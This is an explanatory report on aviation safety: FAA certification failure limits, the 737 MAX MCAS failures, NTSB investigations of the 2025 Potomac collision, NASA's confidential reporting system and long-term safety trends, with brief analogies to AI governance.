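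The accident rate was approximate, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 conditions were assumed for convenience. The FAA says it has kept the resulting figures because planes designed using them have had an acceptable record, and that the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so it's easy to overstate how much safety it guarantees. Suppose 5,000 planes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in total. A single failure condition right at the limit would be expected to occur 0.3 times in the life of the fleet, which fits the FAA's requirement that it not be anticipated to happen in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, about 30 catastrophes would be expected. The method gives acceptable results only if most conditions are much rarer than the limit allows.

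No manufacturer could confirm the figure by flying, either. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and Boeing flew the 737-10 for about 2,060 hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the measurable failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine.

Because such calculations can go wrong, the FAA gives priority to an older rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the plane survives. They can exclude a failure only if it is so implausible that any experienced person would agree it wouldn't happen, and they may not use probabilities to make that argument.

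### Two channels and a shared fault

The usual way to survive a single failure is to install a spare. Suppose a plane has two flight computers, either of which can control it alone, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. Losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. That is a tenth of the limit of 1 in a billion, achieved with two fairly ordinary computers.

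Now suppose one failure in a hundred comes from something the computers share, such as a power supply, and disables both. That would happen once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times more often than the limit allows and 1,000 times more often than in the first calculation. Better computers wouldn't help much, and neither would a third one on the same power supply. The design would meet the limit only if the shared cause accounted for no more than one failure in 10,000.

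Under the FAA's definition, failures that the applicant can't show to be independent count as a single failure. So the design with the shared power supply breaks the older rule, however low its calculated probability of failure. The FAA's examples of shared causes include fires, leaking fluid, maintenance errors and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems. To find shared causes, engineers check which equipment sits close together, what a burst tire or a bird strike could damage, and whether the same design or manufacturing mistake could affect both channels.

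A failure that nobody notices is also dangerous. If the backup computer can fail silently and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5% of the time on average. The chance that the main computer fails while the backup is broken is then about 1 in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. Applicants therefore have to account for the whole time a hidden failure could last, which may be many flights.

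### Checking the software

Two computers that run the same program share every mistake in it. Software doesn't wear out the way a pump does, and engineers can't look up how often a line of code will be wrong. They therefore control how people write and check the program. The main standard for this is DO-178C, published in 2011 to replace a 1992 version.

The standard has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, down to E. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the demands at level A. Engineers turn what the aircraft system must do into requirements for the software, turn those into more detailed requirements, and then write the code. They must be able to trace every step in both directions.

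For example, an airliner may be required to sound an alarm if it descends below a certain height with its landing gear up. An inspector should be able to trace that requirement to the software requirements that came from it, the code that implements them and the tests that show the alarm works. The inspector should also be able to pick any piece of code and find the requirement that called for it. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect even if it works, and so does behavior that no test covers. Someone other than the person who produced the evidence has to review it.

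Tracing can show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, but it is much less useful when a requirement is itself a bad idea. It also depends on people specifying the program's behavior in advance, so it suits machine learning poorly.

### What certification costs and what it opens

An aircraft maker can use most of this work to seek approval abroad. The FAA and European regulators aligned their rules and guidance on system failures in the 1980s. The one substantive difference was that the Europeans had a separate "hazardous" category, which the FAA added to its rule in August 2024. One safety analysis can therefore serve both regulators. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* describes working with other countries' authorities on their own approval of an aircraft for import, so a second regulator still makes its own decision, but it already has much of the evidence.

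Airlines order planes before regulators approve them, which suggests that they expect certification to succeed. By the time the FAA approved the 737-10, sold as the MAX 10, in October 2026, more than 30 customers worldwide had ordered 1,555 of them, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). They may have had little choice but to order early, though, since airlines ordering a 737 MAX from Boeing in 2026 could not expect it until the 2030s.

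The FAA says a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify, and a changed version of an approved type takes three to five. Dourado, in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, writes that developing an airliner through type certification can cost billions of dollars. That figure includes engineering that any careful manufacturer would do anyway, so it doesn't show how much the rules add. Dourado often criticizes regulators for being too strict, but accepts that the airline business "doesn't work without a high safety bar".

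Delay can be expensive too. Boeing (2025) took a $4.9 billion charge in one quarter on the 777X, a large jet that was still awaiting certification in May 2026. Costs this large favor companies that already make airliners, so the certainty the rules give Boeing or Airbus may be worth little to a newcomer.

The rules can change after a manufacturer applies, even though in principle they are fixed on the application date. Boeing unveiled the MAX 10 in 2017. In 2020, after two crashes of the MAX 8, a smaller plane in the same family, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed what the MAX 10 had to include. The FAA approved the plane almost a decade after its unveiling, and Boeing expects the first deliveries in 2027.

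### The Boeing 737 MAX

Manufacturers have a reason to keep updating old designs, because a changed version takes less time to certify than a new type. Boeing's 737, for example, dates from the 1960s. In January 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as an amended version of the previous 737. The FAA regarded the changes as minor and certified the plane in March 2017.

The changes included new engines that altered how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the plane seemed close to a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. The MAX had two sensors measuring that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Quartz, a business news site, reported in 2019 that no other system could stop MCAS from forcing the plane into a dive if the sensor data was wrong.

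An unwanted dive close to the ground can kill everyone aboard. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic on the severity scale, the rule against single failures would have excluded a design that one bad sensor could defeat. But the NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it at once.

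The rating greatly affected what Boeing had to prove. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. A function that depends on that sensor alone just meets the limit for a major failure, but misses the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. Because the rules started from the rating, every later step could follow them and still lead to approval of the wrong design.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 more, for a total of 346. On both flights, false readings from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the crew fought it. The Lion Air pilots were searching a paper manual as the plane went down. Another pilot told Quartz that the training for the new model was an hour's lesson on an iPad.

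Under the FAA's current guide, an applicant may count on the crew's response when rating a failure, but not as a substitute for proper design, and must consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The 2024 edition also carries out Congress's instruction in the 2020 Act that manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to respond.

### The part played by delegation

Delegation dates from the 1920s and also covered the MAX's flight software. Quartz reported that the FAA authorized a team of Boeing engineers to inspect, test and issue certificates on its behalf, and later approved their findings.

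The FAA replies that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves". It says that delegation adds outside expertise under strict supervision, that Congress had told it to delegate more, and that its own engineers and test pilots took part in flight tests of MCAS. It also argues that without delegation, the growth of American aviation would probably have been stifled.

Both accounts can be accurate. An agency that delegates has to choose what to examine itself, and a mild hazard rating makes a function seem safe to leave to the company. The people best placed to challenge Boeing's rating worked for Boeing, which had reasons to avoid changes that would require more pilot training. Even a conscientious engineer in that position needs someone outside the company to recheck the basic assumptions.

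The FAA has since taken back some of this work. For the MAX 7, the smallest MAX, it did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and how pilots respond to them (FAA, 2026). It approved the plane in August 2026, after almost a decade.

### Did regulation fail, or did it work?

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle the fault but let the planes keep flying. After the second crash, dozens of countries banned the MAX before the United States did. Boeing's chief executive appealed directly to President Trump to keep it in the air. Trump announced the American grounding on March 13, and the FAA's acting head said new satellite data on the flights justified it.

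The MAX stayed on the ground for nearly two years. Boeing replaced its chief executive and, in January 2020, estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. Before the FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors and stays off when they disagree. The plane already carried both sensors, so comparing them from the beginning would have cost far less.

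Quartz described the story as a failure by both companies and regulators. It said the FAA had raised no major objections during development and had handed more and more certification work to manufacturers. Steve Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Quartz that the developers of automated systems need independent oversight and can't be left "to police themselves".

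Others can point to the grounding as proof that regulation works. Governments grounded a best-selling airliner worldwide within days of a second accident, kept it out of service until its maker had fixed it, and changed the law. Few industries face this kind of intervention. Quartz noted that American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and that regulators step in only after a defect appears.

The grounding shows that regulators had the power to stop an unsafe plane and eventually used it, but they left the MAX flying for more than four months after the first crash. Certification is supposed to find such faults before anyone dies, and in this case it failed. The existing rules would have excluded the design if Boeing had rated the hazard correctly or the FAA had corrected the rating.

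The episode also weakens part of the certainty claim. Countries recognize one another's approvals because they trust the regulator that issued them, and in March 2019 dozens of them stopped trusting the FAA's judgment almost at once. Airlines that had planned their schedules around an approved plane could not use it. Still, airlines kept buying the MAX. They have ordered more than 7,000 since 2016, according to Head Topics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*.

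### The door plug and Boeing's position in 2026

In January 2024, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in midair, but nobody died. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some versions of the plane use for an emergency exit. The NTSB found that workers had removed the plug's four retaining bolts to get access for a repair and had not put them back.

The approved design included the bolts, so this time the failure was in the factory, where the production certificate is supposed to ensure that every plane matches the design. The underlying defect came from a supplier, and Head Topics reports that the incident was partly due to "travelled work", meaning jobs done away from their assigned place on the assembly line. Boeing's vice president of quality, Hector Silva, said that each team doing the work had decided whether to hold a plane back, and that they had decided inconsistently.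 Boeing now applies one standard and says it has halved the amount of travelled work.

The FAA responded by capping Boeing's MAX production at 38 planes a month, and output fell well below that in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. After inspecting the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026 it cleared Boeing to build 47 a month, according to a Seattle Times report carried by AviationPros. Before the two crashes, Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month.

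The FAA had also taken away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates for some planes. The FAA (2026) compared eight months of results, found similar production quality whether Boeing or the FAA did the inspections, and returned the authority for all planes of both types on July 20, 2026. The comparison is better evidence than a promise to improve, although Boeing's inspectors knew they were being compared with the FAA's.

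Boeing is now struggling to use the freedom it has regained. In October its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that raising 737 MAX production to 47 a month was taking longer than expected, and he postponed the increase to 52 until the second half of 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). In November the company was making about 42 a month.

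Some limits remain. FAA inspectors are still stationed in Boeing's factories, and a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, has to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes, as *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on November 23. The MAX 10's approval also triggered deadlines for the rest of the MAX family. New MAX jets will need an improved angle-of-attack system from October 2027, and existing ones by October 2029, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). The system calculates the angle from other measurements as a check on the two physical sensors, giving the MAX a third source for the reading that MCAS once took from a single sensor.

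## How do investigations and confidential reports prevent the next accident?

Certification deals with failures that engineers can foresee. Accident investigators study failures that somebody missed or misjudged, as Boeing misjudged MCAS, and try to prevent them from happening again. Confidential reports of close calls can reveal the same kinds of weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Much of the evidence supports the claim that learning from accidents and close calls has made flying safer, but in 2025 two aircraft collided near Washington after years of warnings about that location.

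### From the wreckage to a probable cause

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

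After a major crash, the NTSB sends a "go-team" led by an investigator-in-charge, who is a senior career employee. The team sets up a command post near the site, usually in a hotel, and splits into groups for subjects such as the engines, the weather, air traffic control and the crew's performance. The groups report progress every evening, and the team usually stays four to ten days, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that a large inquiry can involve more than 100 specialists.

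Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders. One stores flight data such as altitude and speed, and the other stores cockpit sounds, including the radio. Specialists analyze them in Washington while the rest of the team works at the scene. In the Potomac collision, the helicopter also had a voice recorder, and its recording differed from the tower's. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33, but poor reception cut out that word. Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that." With only the tower's recording, investigators might have thought that the crew ignored an instruction they never heard. These details come from the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB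 Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to *The Party System* (NTSB, 2025). It therefore makes other organizations "parties" to an investigation, and they lend it people who know the aircraft and how the airline flies it. The parties usually include the airline, the makers of the plane and its engines, and the unions. The FAA is a party to every aviation investigation by law. Companies may not send lawyers or anyone else who works on litigation, and those they send report to the NTSB.

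Parties also agree not to discuss the investigation in public. An airline may tell reporters how many planes of the same type it owns, but it may not say that the crashed plane had no relevant maintenance problems, because that is for the investigators to decide.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the people who know a part best may work for the company that made it. The NTSB tries to limit the problem by separating facts from analysis. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy, but NTSB staff analyze the evidence without them. A party that disagrees can submit its own proposed cause, which goes into the public file. Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation, still questions how independent the NTSB can be when it relies so heavily on outside help. It reports that the agency has fewer than 100 investigative staff for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, on a budget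 that has hardly changed since the late 1990s. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study that an earlier NTSB chairman requested, recommended strengthening the party process.

The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. Its five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then vote on the "probable cause" in a public meeting. The probable cause can include earlier failures as well as the last one. For the Potomac collision, the board named failures by the FAA, the control tower, the helicopter crew and the Army, and also listed contributing factors.

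### Recommendations that the FAA can refuse

The board also votes on recommendations, 50 of them in this case. It can make recommendations before the final report. On March 11, 2025, six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever planes were landing on runway 33. Three days later, the FAA went further and took that stretch off its charts.

The NTSB can't order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to do anything, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains. The secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must answer each recommendation within 90 days but may refuse it, under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

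The Potomac investigation found that the FAA had refused to adopt an earlier safety recommendation. In 2015, controllers' mistakes contributed to two midair collisions, in South Carolina and San Diego, that killed seven people. The NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to teach the two cases to their controllers. All three companies did, but the FAA replied that it already trained controllers in "threat and error management," a method of spotting and handling risks. In 2022 it said it did not intend to add the cases, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action." None of the Reagan National controllers interviewed in 2025 recognized the term "threat and error management," according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Nobody can show that the lessons would have prevented the collision, but the FAA's training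 had evidently not had the effect the agency described.

There is a case for letting the FAA refuse the NTSB's recommendations, because a regulator has to weigh costs and consider risks that an investigator looking at one crash may not see. But this leaves the NTSB with only publicity and persistence, and both are weakest between crashes.

### Why the investigator is separate from the regulator

Congress took almost 40 years to arrive at this division of labor. After the Commerce Department judged its own part in the 1935 crash that killed Senator Cutting, the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents independently. In 1940 Roosevelt gave the board's work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules, so investigators again worked for an agency whose rules they might have to criticize.

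When the FAA took over the rules in 1958, investigations stayed with the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1967 the investigators became the NTSB, which, like the FAA, was part of the Department of Transportation. Congress removed the board from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which became law in January 1975. Airways explains that the board was separated because an investigation may have to cover the government's own regulators, infrastructure and oversight.

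The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigated the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport. The FAA would probably have been gentler on itself, since it had drawn the helicopter route, employed the controllers and reviewed the safety data. It was also, by law, a party to the inquiry, and NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy testified that it repeatedly failed to hand over information investigators had asked for, even after agreeing to. At the NTSB's hearing, officials separated FAA managers from their subordinates out of concern that sitting together was influencing the answers.

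The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. The 1958 Act contained a similar bar, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014). The regulations also restrict testimony by NTSB staff, partly to keep the board impartial and partly to avoid spending public money on private disputes.

In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, after an engine broke apart, killing more than 100 people. The plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB's report at trial, including to support punitive damages. United and General Electric, which had made the engine, asked the judge to exclude any mention of the report, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recounted in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991). If such reports decided who paid, companies would have strong reasons to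 be guarded with investigators and to fight over the wording. Excluding the reports means injured people can't show a jury the most thorough analysis of what happened to them, though they can still use the investigators' factual findings and hire their own experts to interpret them.

### TWA Flight 514

An investigation begins only after a crash, and by then another crew has sometimes already encountered the same hazard and survived. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Washington's Dulles airport in cloud and strong winds. A controller cleared it to approach while it was 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for the last part of the approach, which left almost no room above a ridge on the way. The plane sank a little lower in rough air and hit Mount Weather, killing all 92 people aboard.

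Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots. Airlines had no routine way to pass such warnings to one another, and this one did not reach TWA. The magazine Flying traces the founding of ASRS to this lack of sharing.

The NTSB blamed both the crew's decision to descend and the unclear procedures that had led to it. It noted that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers interpreted these clearances differently. Within weeks of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to fit large jets with an alarm that sounds when the plane gets too close to the ground.

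The FAA also set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised limited protection to people who used it. Pilots distrusted the offer because they would be reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA realized that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's article *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It asked NASA, which knew aviation but had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it, according to the FAA's website.

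### What a pilot gets for reporting a mistake

A pilot who unintentionally enters restricted airspace can report it to NASA. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, perhaps from radar, it may formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot meets the conditions in NASA (2021). The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not have revealed that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years and must have filed the report within 10 days. Even if the pilot does not meet these conditions, the FAA may not use the report itself as evidence unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

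The FAA gives up little by offering immunity. Punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes, and without the offer the FAA would never hear about most of them. But the immunity has value only because the FAA could otherwise take away a license, which matters for AI reporting schemes modeled on ASRS.

People also file reports for reasons other than immunity. About 42% of reports involve no broken rules, according to AOPA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes reports from pilots, controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators.

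At least two analysts read each report. They look for the hazard behind the event and flag anything that falls into one of seven categories needing immediate action. Analysts combine reports of the same event. NASA removes the names of people and companies, and any other identifying details, before a report goes into a public database. When a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else could fix it. It also publishes newsletters that airlines use in training, and holds monthly calls with the FAA and other interested groups.

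NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in all, according to the program's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Like the NTSB, it can only issue warnings. NASA (2021) describes itself as an "honest broker," separate from employers and the regulator.

A large number of reports is evidence that people trust the reporting system, but not that it has prevented accidents, because nobody can count the crashes that would have happened otherwise. Report counts also don't measure danger, since a rise in reports about one airport might mean that it has become riskier or only that its pilots have become more willing to report. NASA's reports are first-hand accounts, and they are best at explaining what went wrong. To measure how often something goes wrong, an analyst needs data that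 don't depend on anyone's choice to report.

### The 83% claim

Airlines began pooling such data after two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA jumbo jet off Long Island, killed 340 people. In February 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within 10 years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union had already formed a joint safety team that January (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). Government and industry then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which Higgins would like AI companies to imitate.

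The team develops remedies for the most dangerous problems it finds, and airlines adopt them voluntarily. Much of its information comes through a companion program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which had more than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines. A non-profit contractor, the MITRE Corporation, strips out identifying details and combines the data. The program can draw on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, radar tracks from more than 120 million flights, and onboard data from more than 32 million flights. An airline that sees a risky approach once a year might think little of it, but a hundred such events across the industry would be hard to dismiss.

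The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk of commercial aviation in the United States fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. This is a weaker claim than saying that data sharing cut deaths by 83%.

"Fatality risk" here means the chance of dying on a flight chosen at random. Each accident is scored by the share of people aboard who died, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The total is then divided by the number of flights. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 serious accidents over 23 years add up to 13.9. If airlines made about 10 million flights a year, the risk was roughly 1 in 17 million per flight.

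Experts haven't agreed on a single best measure of airline safety. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) lists fatal accidents per million departures, fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours and aircraft destroyed per million departures. An accident that kills one of 200 people on board counts as one accident in a fatal accident rate but as only 0.005 in the fatality risk. The White House commission set its 80% goal for the fatal accident rate, so an 83% fall in fatality risk doesn't prove that airlines met it.

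The dates matter even more. No passenger died in a crash of a scheduled American airline in either 1998 or 2008, so the figure must rest on averages over longer periods, and the result depends on which years they include. A starting average that included 1996 would be unusually high. The end point is also lucky, because it comes just before the February 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York. That crash killed all 49 people aboard, adding a full planeload of deaths when the yearly average was about 0.6 planeloads.

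Even if the 83% is accurate, the FAA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities," and doesn't say how much each contributed. Some kinds of accident have nearly disappeared, which is better evidence of learning. The FAA lists wind shear and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground, as TWA 514's crew did. Investigators had identified these hazards, and engineers and airlines found specific remedies, such as the alarm that the FAA ordered in 1974.

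The team's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025, the year of the Potomac collision.

### What the records showed before the collision

The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the Potomac at a maximum height of 200 feet, but the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Planes landing on runway 33 crossed the river there. Even a helicopter flying exactly as the chart recommended would have passed about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed from the bank. Some Army pilots thought the altitude limit kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do that.

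Several organizations had records of helicopters and airplanes coming close to each other near the airport. The NTSB compiled them after the accident:

| Record | Period | Close calls | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
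| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet of height | 2021–2024 | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |

The radar count covers 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings, and about one in 62 involved an encounter under the wider definition. Those 15,214 encounters shouldn't all be called near misses, because the radar data don't show whether the pilots could see each other, and controllers at Reagan National routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from planes they had in sight. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are harder to excuse.

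Pooled data on collision warnings missed the greatest danger near Reagan National, where helicopters on Route 4 flew at 200 feet. Airliners carry a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when a collision is near, but it gives no such instructions to planes descending below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. From 2020 to 2025, the system gave these instructions less often near Reagan National than nationally, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7, so this common indicator was reassuring.

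Outside the FAA, nobody had all the relevant data. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Pentagon policy required such monitoring, but nobody had funded it. In the 13 months up to the collision, 260 of the 523 flights along that stretch of Route 4 went above the limit at least once, and the Army didn't know. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, didn't have the radar data and saw its pooled data three to six months late. Helicopter operators often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. One that did find out changed its procedures, which suggests that information can improve safety quickly when it reaches the right people.

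The FAA had most of the data. Its software, which scans radar tracks for risky encounters, flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them one by one, mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. An FAA manager conceded that different reviewers might judge the same encounter differently. Nobody routinely analyzed the encounters together to see where they clustered. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged they had missed the signs.

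The tower's own controllers had already found the dangerous place, which a clerk searching hundreds of airports would have had much more trouble finding than an investigator who knew where to look. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided there in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the river, over a highway. They recalled no explanation of why managers didn't adopt the idea, though one remembered being told that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no documents recording the proposals or a reply.

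The group tried again in 2022, partly because of the radar software's reports. It asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for collisions on the ground, but it accepted the group's other changes, which adjusted helicopter zone boundaries in response to noise complaints. The FAA required yearly reviews of its helicopter charts but could not produce a record of any for Washington.

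In 1974, the warning about Mount Weather stayed within United, but by 2025 the warnings had reached the FAA, which could have moved the helicopter route. ASRS had published an April 2024 report in which a pilot said that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the plane on its approach to another runway, that the tower had given no warning, and that the airport needed better separation between helicopters and airplanes.

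Homendy's testimony offers an explanation for why so many close calls had so little effect. Each one that ended safely seemed to confirm that pilots could keep their own distance. When people gradually accept a practice as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet, sociologists call it "normalization of deviance," a term from a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Reviewers checking for broken rules were unlikely to notice the problem, since the rules allowed pilots to separate themselves from other aircraft by sight.

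Pressure to keep planes moving made the danger worse. Controllers described a "make it work" culture at an airport with too many arrivals and little space. They sent some planes to runway 33 to make room for others, and a controller asked the regional jet's crew to switch there from a different runway. The NTSB's probable cause includes relying too much on pilots' eyesight "in order to promote efficient traffic flow." Traffic growth had reduced the margin of safety. A former quality specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers discouraged reports of planes flying too close together because they made the tower "look bad," and that she suffered retaliation for raising problems. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting.

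The collision narrows the claim that aviation learns from investigations and reports but doesn't refute it, since airliners had gone almost 16 years without a disaster on this scale in the United States. Collecting reports prevents accidents only if somebody has the duty to look for patterns in them and the authority to act on them. The FAA had both, but it was also responsible for keeping traffic moving. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter by distance instead of judgment, to publish a database of these encounters, and to tell pilots and operators promptly when they have been in one.

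The NTSB has also asked for equipment that would help even when the FAA misses a pattern. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position, but most don't have to carry a receiver that shows them other aircraft. The NTSB had wanted such receivers on sightseeing planes in crowded areas since a 2019 collision in Alaska, but in November 2024 the FAA replied that its current rules were adequate. Two months later, the crew of the jet over the Potomac heard only "Traffic, traffic," 20 seconds before impact. In the NTSB's simulation, a receiver would have warned them 59 seconds before impact and told them where to look. The FAA now supports requiring receivers, but Congress has had competing bills. According to the NTSB, the ROTOR Act would require receivers wherever aircraft must broadcast their position, and the ALERT Act would not.

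## Do people fly because flying is safe, and does the same hold for AI users?

The trust claim is that safety rules made people willing to fly. Flying became much safer as air travel grew, but passengers have usually come back within months of even the most frightening crashes. They may come back because they trust regulators and investigators, or because they don't think much about safety when they buy a ticket, and researchers can't tell which from studies of accidents. The claim is harder to defend for AI, which more than a billion people use even though no regulator certified it first.

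### Fewer deaths, more passengers

Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, estimates the chance that someone who boards a commercial flight will die on it. He divides deaths by boardings worldwide and counts deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The first two columns below give his figures, from the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The last column is an illustration that prices each risk for an imagined traveler who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death.

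| Period | Chance of death per boarding | Price of the risk, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | $28.57 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | $13.33 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | $7.69 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | $3.70 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | $1.27 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | $0.73 |

By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. Barnett credits several causes, including collision-avoidance equipment, better training and the work of the FAA and NTSB, but he measured the decline and not how much each cause contributed to it.

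Over the same years, traffic grew almost fifteenfold, from 310 million passengers in 1970 to 4.56 billion in 2019, according to IndexMundi's *World*, a page of international statistics. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO, which also counted 387 deaths that year, up from 296 in 2024. That is 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about 1 in 13 million, close to Barnett's latest estimate. Averages over several years are steadier than annual totals, which one crash can dominate, as an Air India crash that killed 260 people did in 2025. The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA (2026)), reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

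Two long trends in the same direction don't show that one caused the other, and comparing regions doesn't support the claim that people fly because flying is safe. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, about six times the world rate, yet their traffic grew by 9.8%, faster than any other region's. North American airlines had far fewer accidents per flight, and their traffic grew by 0.4%. African traffic is growing from a small base, and its airlines may have expanded for many reasons, but a poor safety record evidently did not prevent that growth.

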